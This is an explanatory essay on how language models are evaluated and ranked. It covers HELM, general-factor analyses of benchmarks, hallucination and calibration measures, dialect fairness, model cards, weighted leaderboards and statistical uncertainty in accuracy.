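*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to compare many models on several measures. It tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising text, using seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. Another 26 scenarios tested particular abilities and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation. The project took 4,939 runs, which cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours on graphics processors.

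Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common, so nobody could tell whether one measure followed another across models.

In the completed table, accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated strongly in every scenario, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Bias and toxicity were low on average and hardly differed between models, so they did not follow accuracy or help in choosing a model.

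Part of the strong correlation comes from the definitions. HELM measured robustness as a model's worst-case accuracy on questions altered by changes such as typing errors, and fairness as its worst-case accuracy under changes such as a different dialect. A model that can't answer a question loses the point on accuracy, robustness and fairness. Suppose ten models have accuracies from 30% to 80%, and each loses a fifth of its right answers when typing errors appear. Their robustness scores will run from 24% to 64% and correlate perfectly with accuracy, although all ten are equally robust. Dividing each model's robustness score by its accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues did for agents, removes this effect.

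That ratio also shows exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, with 72.6%. With the changes, its accuracy fell to 38.9%, only 54% of the original figure. The correlation across 30 models can be strong even when a few models drop this much, and a buyer might be considering one of those few.

### The return to a single score

A year later, the same group released a smaller version, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). The group dropped robustness and fairness because both had correlated well with accuracy. It had found that calibration was not redundant with accuracy, but dropped it too because many companies no longer revealed the probabilities their models assigned to answers.

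This left one quality score for each scenario, and Liang and colleagues had to combine these scores into a ranking. They thought it dubious to average different kinds of scores, such as exact matches and translation quality, so they used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. They warned that this figure depends on which other models are in the table.

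| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92% | 48% | 67% | 67% |
| B | 88% | 83% | 54% | 33% | 78% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 52% | | 44% |
| D | 55% | 45% | 50% | | 11% |

When models are ranked by how often they beat each other, adding new models can change the order of the existing ones. For example, model A beats model B on two of three tests, so A leads when only those two are compared. Models C and D score lower than B on every test, but both beat A on the third. Adding them puts B first, although A's and B's scores have not changed. A plain average gives A 78.3% and B 75.0% regardless of which other models are included.

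HELM's later leaderboards use the plain average. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, lists HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety as its flagship leaderboards. HELM Safety ranks models by their mean score over five tests, and *HELM Arabic* (2025) also compares models by a mean score. HELM has therefore moved back towards one number per table, though it keeps safety in a separate table. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026 and will not add new evaluations to the leaderboards.

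The safety average has become hard to use for comparing models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, shows that most models released in 2024 and 2025 have a HELM Safety score between 0.90 and 0.98. Safety is important, but reporting such similar scores alongside accuracy adds little to the comparison.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

The people who dropped robustness from HELM Lite had good reason to think that one number could convey much of what several would. Suppose that 100 pupils sit exams in physics, chemistry and French, and those who do well in one tend to do well in the others. A single hidden quantity, which we might call general ability, could then explain much of the difference between pupils. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores such a quantity would explain, and how much is specific to each exam. *From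 Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this method to AI, treating language models as the pupils and tasks as the exams. The method does not require models to think like pupils.

A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If there are k benchmarks, each with the same spread of scores, and every pair has the same correlation r, this first component explains a share of

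(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the total variation. With ten unrelated benchmarks (r = 0) the share is 10%. With correlations of 0.5 it is 55%, and with correlations of 0.72 it is about 75%.

Four studies of language models found that one dominant component explains a large share of the variation in scores: *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026).

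| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | Many public models | Standard tests | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |

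Even random scores have a largest component, so the cybersecurity researchers repeated their calculation on 500 tables of random numbers. Only the first component of the real scores was larger than chance would explain. For comparison, psychologists typically attribute 40% to 60% of the variation in human test results to general intelligence.

These results are the best argument for reporting one number. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts two extreme views of benchmarks. In the first, which many leaderboards imply and the paper calls naive, each benchmark measures a separate ability. In the second, one ability explains everything the benchmarks share. The figures above are much nearer to the second. If a model's position on one benchmark largely predicts its position on the next nine, a table of ten scores mostly repeats one score with different noise. Averaging the scores reduces the noise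 and gives readers a more dependable figure that is easier to remember. The shared factor also doesn't seem to be a statistical accident, because within each family of models, the main components in the 2024 study rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

A combined score can also measure progress over a longer period than any single test, because tests saturate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in that month, and the leader on Epoch AI's *Models* page, released two years later, scored 166. A single test that o1-mini could partly solve is probably saturated by now.

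The index is much less useful for choosing between the top models. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, with a 90% interval from 158.4 to 170.3. That interval is about 12 points wide, which equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. The ten best models on the list all scored between 158 and 166.

### Why one factor doesn't settle the choice

A large general factor in a table of 156 models describes how models differ over the whole range, from weak to strong, but a buyer is usually choosing among the strong ones. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of its general ability and a part specific to that benchmark. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the specific part has a standard deviation of 5. General ability then explains 20² / (20² + 5²), or 94%, of the variation in scores. Among the few leading models that the buyer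 is comparing, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, while that of the specific part is still 5. General ability then explains 3² / (3² + 5²), or 26%, of the variation relevant to the buyer's choice.

This is probably why GPT-4 clearly led HELM Lite overall while other models won some of the individual tests. Yi, a model with only 34 billion parameters, did best on questions about stories. Llama 2 did best on factual questions when models were given no source text, and Google's PaLM 2 did best when they were given one.

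The number of factors also depends on the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises an analysis of 29 models on HELM that found three factors, which the researchers labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension was related to the other two but distinct from them, correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The paper also describes another analysis, which found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro. That would be a striking exception, but some correlations in the same table rest on as few as five models, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

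The studies also disagree on what a strong factor means. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its 75% as a sign that the benchmarks are too similar, and proposes tests of more basic mental skills. Both readings fit the numbers, because a general factor shows that the existing tests overlap but not what a different test would have found.

The most serious limitation is that these studies mostly correlate accuracies with other accuracies. They are good evidence that a model that scores well in mathematics will also score well in science, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it will respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, cost less or treat users equally, because their tables did not include those measures.

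### Hardt on rankings

Moritz Hardt would agree with much of this. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems defends the scientific value of benchmarks, but he defends the rankings they produce rather than the accuracies themselves. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and in October 2026 Quanta Magazine summed up his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He develops the argument in a book, which the institute lists under the same title as the essay.

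Hardt does not extend this defence to the combined rankings of language models. Combining the results of many tests is like combining the votes in an election, and voting theory has found no perfect method for doing that. He argues that the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding weak models like C and D above. A single combined ranking is therefore most stable when its tests are nearly alike, which is also when combining them adds the least.

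He also suspects that rankings disagree partly because models have been trained for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, observe that existing benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways, even when meant to test similar skills. They gave every model the same additional training for a benchmark before testing it, and found that the rankings then agreed better. This supports the idea that a common ability underlies the scores. But the method measures a model's potential after training, while a customer who uses the model as sold gets it without that training, and outsiders can't always train a commercial model further.

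Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, suggests that researchers who defend benchmarks and policy experts who attack them are often talking about different uses of a score. A score can show developers the direction of progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. The general factor and the Epoch index work well as guides to progress. But a hospital or a law firm deciding whether a system is ready needs to know about behaviour that accuracy may not reflect at all.

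### AA-Omniscience: what models do when they don't know

Guessing is one such behaviour. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model admits ignorance or makes something up, because right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to distinguish the two, built for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without searching the web and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

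Another model marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a). A response is partially correct if it is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, for example "25" when the answer is 24.8. The test then reports three figures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

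Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, 300 incorrectly and 20 partially, and abstains on the other 280. Its accuracy is 40%, and its index is 40 − 30 = 10. Its hallucination rate is 300 / 600 = 50%, because the rate leaves out the 400 questions the model got right. A high accuracy therefore doesn't automatically lower the hallucination rate. The index is a penalised score of the kind that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

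When the test came out in November 2025, different models led the rankings by accuracy and by index. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones, using the fact that the share of wrong answers equals the hallucination rate times the share of questions not answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
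| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | About 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy than either but the best index score. With 6,000 questions, a 3-point difference in accuracy is more than three standard errors, so this reversal in ranking is not due to chance.

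A buyer also could not have predicted a model's score on the Omniscience Index from its general ability. Jackson and colleagues compared the index with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at that time combined ten tests of reasoning, programming and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index and poorly on the Omniscience Index, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the opposite. Among open models, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The 75% general factor also came from Artificial Analysis data, so results on the firm's accuracy tests largely agree with one another but differ from results on its test of guessing.

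Hallucination rates differ even more among newer models. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a hallucination rate of 59% and ranked second on the Intelligence Index at the time. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these rates even though it was also the most accurate and most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam.

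The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly, so it has to be combined with accuracy to find the share of all questions that get false answers. A model with a rate of 59% would give false answers to about 18% of all questions if it answered 70% correctly, and to about 35% if it answered 40% correctly. At either level of accuracy, a model with a rate of 4% would give false answers to only about 1% or 2% of all questions.

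The index has a weakness that its makers acknowledge. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. The two real models that abstained most still attempted 42% and 65% of the questions, but a good index score isn't reliable evidence of knowledge. The hallucination rate is worse in this respect, since a model that answered nothing would have a perfect 0%.

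Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer in a future version. The silent model would still score 0, but most of the others would rise above it. The ranking would also change. By the figures in the table, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, whereas Haiku is ahead under the full penalty. Claude 4.1 Opus would stay narrowly ahead of Grok 4, but would lose that lead if the penalty fell below about 0.4. Reporting accuracy and hallucination rate separately avoids choosing one penalty for everyone and lets readers apply one that suits their work.

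The test is also a limited guide to ordinary use. Its makers selected questions that were hard for leading models, so the rates don't show how often a model makes things up in a typical conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and revised the questions, which might favour related models, although GPT-5's own result suggests that any advantage was small. The rates also come from models that were told in the prompt to abstain when unsure, and Moon's experiments with small models showed how much abstention can depend on a single line of the prompt.

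### Calibration error on a very hard test

Humanity's Last Exam approaches the same problem by asking each model how confident it is and reporting its calibration error. On a test this hard, calibration error can depend largely on accuracy, so it is not necessarily an independent measure.

When models are far too confident, their calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises. For example, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer but gets only 10% right has a calibration error of 80 points. If its successor also assigns 90% to every answer but gets 60% right, the error falls to 30 points. The drop comes entirely from higher accuracy, and the successor's confidence scores still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

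When a model is underconfident, raising its accuracy without changing its confidence increases its calibration error. If a model always claims 30% confidence, raising its accuracy from 40% to 90% increases the error from 10 points to 60. The underconfident agents on CORE-Bench were in this position. The same effect may partly explain why Liang and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration improved together on one HELM scenario but moved in opposite directions on another.

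If the evaluator also reports average confidence, a reader can tell whether calibration error fell because accuracy changed or because the model became less confident. The cause is a change in accuracy if confidence stayed the same, and lower confidence if accuracy stayed about the same. Calibration error and average confidence do not replace a separate measure of discrimination, like the one Rabanser and colleagues used for agents.

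### Dialects and false beliefs

HELM's finding that fairness follows accuracy came largely from questions with small, deliberate changes. On text from real speakers, the most accurate model was still much worse for one group. Meta's OPT predicted the tweets in one HELM scenario better than any other model, but it needed 2.114 bits per byte (lower is better) for African American English, 40% more than the 1.506 it needed for White English.

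Models that reason accurately in a standard language can do much worse in a dialect. Stanford HAI reports results for 12 models on a test of everyday reasoning in Slovenian. In standard Slovenian, 11 of them scored between 82.0% and 99.8%. In the dialect of Cerkno, a small town, eight of the 12 scored between 49.2% and 57.8%. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%, and at least seven models that did well in the standard language scored close to chance in the dialect. The best dialect score was 88.6%. More capable models may well lose less, and the ranking by accuracy might stay the same. But a buyer who saw only a score of 85% or 90% in standard Slovenian would not know that the model could be close to guessing in the Cerkno dialect.

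Robustness to typing errors doesn't guarantee robustness to other things either. Stanford HAI also describes a test of whether models can tell belief from knowledge. Models did well when a false statement was presented as something another person believed. When it was presented as the user's own belief, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. The gap between the two models grew from at most about 8 points to 50. Results from two models don't establish a general pattern, but they show that a high score can hide a weakness many users would run into.

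### Trade-offs in the AI Index

Section 3.10 of the AI Index collects studies in which improving one quality of an AI system made another worse. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face pictures and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can identify individuals in the data, improved privacy on all four sets. It also reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, and in some set-ups accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points. The methods for improving fairness worked only on the set with the greatest imbalance between groups.

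Wasif and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when several hospitals trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with little data fared worst, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness steadier, but needed two to three times as much computing power.

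HELM compared finished models, and the better-made ones were often better in several ways. Kemmerzell and Schreiner instead changed one thing about a system and measured what else changed. Both patterns can hold together. Expensive cars tend to be faster and safer than cheap ones, yet adding armour to a car slows it down. A buyer choosing among finished models needs comparisons like HELM's, while a developer deciding how to train a model needs experiments like Kemmerzell and Schreiner's.

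Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models for robustness, accuracy and the avoidance of toxic output. GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91) and accuracy (0.67), which agrees with HELM. The much smaller Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxicity (0.98) because it was the most likely to refuse toxic prompts. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 and 0.42 for avoiding toxicity. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are similar in size but were at opposite ends of the toxicity scale, so the difference probably comes more from what their developers trained them to refuse than from how capable they were.

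Three studies of specialised or older systems show that trade-offs between these qualities occur, but not how common they are in the general-purpose models of 2026. Stanford HAI's conclusion that improving one quality "tends to come at the expense of another" is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence. Kemmerzell and Schreiner also tried training on more varied versions of the pictures, which improved robustness, explainability and accuracy together but slightly reduced privacy and fairness.

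### Which measures follow accuracy

| Measure | Relation to accuracy across models | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other benchmarks | Strong over the full range of models | Much weaker among the leaders |
| Robustness to typing errors and rewording | Strong in HELM and in the rewording study by Faghih and colleagues | Partly built into the definitions; occasional collapses |
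| Fairness between dialects | Strong in HELM's altered questions | Losses can be very large with real dialects |
| Consistency of agents | Moderate | Partly built into the formula |
| Calibration error | Either direction | Depends on whether models claim too much or too little confidence |
| Hallucination rate | Weak or none | Needs accuracy beside it |
| Avoidance of toxic output | Weak or none | Few models tested, mostly old ones |

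The measures in the upper rows mostly count right answers under less favourable conditions, and a model that knows more starts with more right answers. Hallucination rate and toxicity avoidance depend on whether a model declines when it should, which developers can change without making the model more knowledgeable. Anyone comparing models of very different strength can therefore leave out ordinary robustness scores at little risk. They can't safely leave out the hallucination rate at any level of accuracy, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy but hallucination rates 17 points apart.

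## Proposals for reporting several measures, and what reports contain today

A buyer can consider a model's hallucination rate only if somebody measures it and publishes it where the buyer will look. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several formats for publishing such figures alongside accuracy. Some leave the choice of measures to the developer, and others let each reader set the weights. One recent system collects the figures others have published and shows which are missing.

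### Results for each group of people

Some of the best-known evidence for splitting up an accuracy score by group comes from tests of programs that label a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African and three European countries to balance the numbers of women and men and of people with darker and lighter skin.

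| Program | Accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by sex alone would not have been enough. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women overall, but far higher for darker-skinned women and far lower for lighter-skinned ones.

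The overall score also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. At the error rates in the table, the same Microsoft program would have had an accuracy of about 97.8% on that mix of people, 4 points higher than on the parliamentarians.

Overall accuracy still ranked the programs correctly for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, since Microsoft's program had the lowest error rate for them. But a buyer who saw only its 93.7% accuracy would not have known that it got one in five darker-skinned women wrong. A buyer who knew that might have decided against using any of the three programs. For darker-skinned men the ranking was misleading, because Face++ made far fewer errors than Microsoft.

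Gebru also helped propose a standard way to publish such results. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that developers release a one- or two-page document with each model. A model card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors likely to affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section gives each metric for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals.

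One of the two sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. They concluded that the program might suit an app that collects happy moments, where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out. The other card compares two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so a card for the early version would have misled users of the later one.

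Splitting a test into many groups makes each group's result less precise and makes it more likely that some group will appear to differ by chance. If 1,000 questions are divided equally among 20 groups, each group has only 50, and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 4.2 points. Even if the model served all the groups equally well, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one group's result would differ from the true figure at the usual 5% significance level. A developer should therefore choose the groups beforehand and make the test large enough to compare them.

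Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that model cards depend on the honesty of whoever writes them, and they recommended outside audits in addition to the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gives developers some incentive to write a card.

### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

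Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that leaderboards should let visitors choose how much weight each measure gets. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built one that does. Developers upload their models, and the platform runs them all on the same data and hardware. It measures accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. A model's fairness score is higher if its answers stay the same when the platform, for example, changes "he" to "they" or swaps a name for one more common in another ethnic group. Its robustness score is higher if its answers stay the same despite typing errors and small changes of wording.

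These measures come in different units, so the platform converts them all into points of accuracy:

1. It turns each measure into something that people want more of. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 GB.
2. It sorts the models by accuracy. For each neighbouring pair, it divides the difference in the other measure by the difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign.
3. It averages these ratios to get an exchange rate. If the rate for memory is 0.5 GB per point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved is worth 2 points.
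4. It divides every measure by its exchange rate and takes a weighted average. By default, accuracy gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally.

The table shows five of the seven entries for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative.

| Model | Accuracy | Memory used | Fairness | Robustness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 4.80 GB | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
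| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 4.14 GB | 93.87 | 77.81 | 70.11 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 9.06 GB | 93.44 | 77.99 | 69.32 |
| Same answer every time | 35.93 | 1.07 GB | 100.00 | 100.00 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 1.69 GB | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

With these default weights, the three most accurate models rank highest. When a visitor moves some of the weight to speed and memory, the small and fast FastText overtakes T5 and rises to third place. DeBERTa, the most accurate model, ranks first under both sets of weights.

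However, the default ranking puts FastText below a program that gives the same answer to every text. This program scores perfectly on fairness and robustness because its answer never changes. Under the published formula, FastText gains about 8.7 points over it for accuracy but loses about 5.0 for fairness and 3.9 for robustness. No sensible user would prefer a program that ignores its input, but a reader who saw only the combined score would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

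The exchange rates also depend on which models are on the leaderboard. RoBERTa and T5 have nearly the same accuracy but very different memory use, so this pair dominates the average for memory. Based on the published figures, a point of accuracy is worth about 2.4 GB with T5 on the leaderboard and about 0.7 GB without it. RoBERTa is more accurate than T5 and uses less memory, so the pair isn't evidence of a trade-off. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extra assumptions in such cases, and they present the rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

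### What the weights decide

Even an index of two measures involves a judgement about what matters. Suppose an evaluator runs two agents five times on each task in a benchmark.

| Agent | Accuracy | Tasks solved in all five runs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 60% | $2.00 |
| B | 81% | 74% | $0.50 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts A (84%) ahead of B (81%). A costs $2.00 per task and B costs $0.50. Dividing the cost per task by the accuracy gives a cost per success of $2.38 for A and $0.62 for B.

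Now suppose the evaluator combines accuracy and five-run success in an index, giving accuracy a weight of w and five-run success the remaining 1 − w. Agent A comes first if

84w + 60(1 − w) > 81w + 74(1 − w)

This simplifies to 3w > 14(1 − w), so w must be greater than 14/17, or about 82%.

| Weight on accuracy | A's index | B's index | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.0 | 81.0 | A |
| 90% | 81.6 | 80.3 | A |
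| 75% | 78.0 | 79.3 | B |
| 50% | 72.0 | 77.5 | B |

Publishing the weights does not fully reveal the judgement behind the index, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the measure. Evaluators often rescale each measure so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100. If the agents on this leaderboard range from 70% to 84% in accuracy and from 20% to 80% in five-run success, A's 3-point lead in accuracy becomes 21 points and B's 14-point lead in five-run success becomes 23. Agent A then needs only about 52% of the weight on accuracy to come first. With 60% of the weight on accuracy, rescaling changes the leader from B to A.

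A buyer can compare the models without the index by working out what a success is worth. Over 100 tasks, A costs $150 more than B and succeeds three more times, so A is the better buy if each success is worth more than $50 and failures do no particular harm. A firm that needs the same task to work every day should choose B, because it is more consistent and cheaper.

Ranking by accuracy alone involves the same kind of judgement, since it puts all the weight on one measure. Readers can see this at once, which is an advantage over an index of ten measures, where few will check how much each one contributes.

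### Rankings built from many tasks

The weighting problem remains even when every measure is an accuracy. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied seven benchmarks that average the scores from several tasks and eleven that use win rates. For each benchmark, they measured how much the ranking of models differed between tasks. They then searched for changes that should not matter but would alter the final ranking as much as possible.

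For the benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This moves every model's expected score towards the level of guessing but keeps the models in the same order on that task. In the example below, Task 1 has two possible answers per question, and half of its labels become random.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Task 1 with half the labels random | New average |
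|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Q | 80% | 68% | 74% | 65% | 66.5% |

P still leads on Task 1 and Q on Task 2, but the overall leader has changed. The random labels halved P's lead on Task 1, which affects the ranking in the same way as halving the task's weight.

The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed, the more its ranking could change. Zhang and Hardt found that task disagreement had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of model pairs that swapped places and 0.77 with the largest move by a single model. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks rank models similarly, they found changes that moved one model by a third of the length of the table. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagree a lot, one model moved by 86% of the length. For the win-rate benchmarks, which they tested by adding weaker models, the two correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50.

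These results come from a deliberate search for the worst case, with some tasks losing up to 99% of their labels, so they don't show how much rankings change in practice. They are also less surprising if the changes are understood as changes in the tasks' weights, because the weights determine the overall ranking unless every task puts the models in the same order. Zhang and Hardt's result is therefore a good argument against relying on a broad benchmark's overall ranking, but not against testing many different abilities and reporting each result.

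Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, replied that the problem is often avoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings meets a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings, but real metrics do not produce every possible set. Gordienko and colleagues treated each metric as a vote and ranked one model above another if it scored better on most metrics. A third model therefore cannot affect the comparison between two others, as it can with win rates.

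Majority voting can instead go round in a circle, as it did for three models on the formal logic questions in MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so ranking the models by who wins on most measures produces a cycle. A search found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but a subject counted if it had just one, so this does not show that cycles are common. When small sets of models were compared on one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, 81% of the comparisons gave a consistent ranking. With three accuracy metrics, virtually all did, but such similar metrics add little to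 one another.

A consistent ranking can still be a poor one. In the example, GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 because its answers are 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter, although it is 25 points less accurate. Majority voting ignores the size of each difference and counts the length of an answer as much as its correctness.

Readers usually want a ranking because they have to choose a model. When a full ranking isn't possible, Gordienko and colleagues suggest that the evaluator first check whether one model beats every other. If none does, the evaluator looks for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and gives readers that group as a shortlist. Readers can then choose from it by whatever matters most to them. Of 80 datasets on OpenML, a collection for comparing learning methods, 40 gave a complete ranking, another 21 gave a single winner, and 18 more gave a shortlist.

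### Two meanings of accuracy

Even readers who want only accuracy can be misled by a report, because the word has two meanings. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

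The two can have the same estimate but different amounts of uncertainty. In the simplest case, with n questions and k runs of each,

- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √( W / (nk) )
- standard error of generalized accuracy = √( (B + W/k) / n )

where W is the average variance between runs of the same question and B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. With a single run, the second formula reduces to the usual √( s(1 − s) / n ).

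In the earlier example, a steady model always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while an erratic model solves each task 80% of the time.

| Model | Runs of each task | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 | 4.0 points |
| Steady | 5 | 0 | 4.0 points |
| Erratic | 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Erratic | 5 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

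Each repeat of the test helps an evaluator estimate the erratic model's accuracy, but repeats add no information about the steady model's. The steady model's accuracy remains uncertain because these 100 tasks may have been unusually easy or hard for it, so only testing it on more tasks would improve the estimate.

Keller and colleagues applied this distinction to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual formula overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy but gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, though more runs can narrow them. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the questions in the test but not on questions like them. A company whose benchmark consists of its own recurring tasks may care only about those tasks, but most people who quote a benchmark score want to describe performance beyond the test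 questions.

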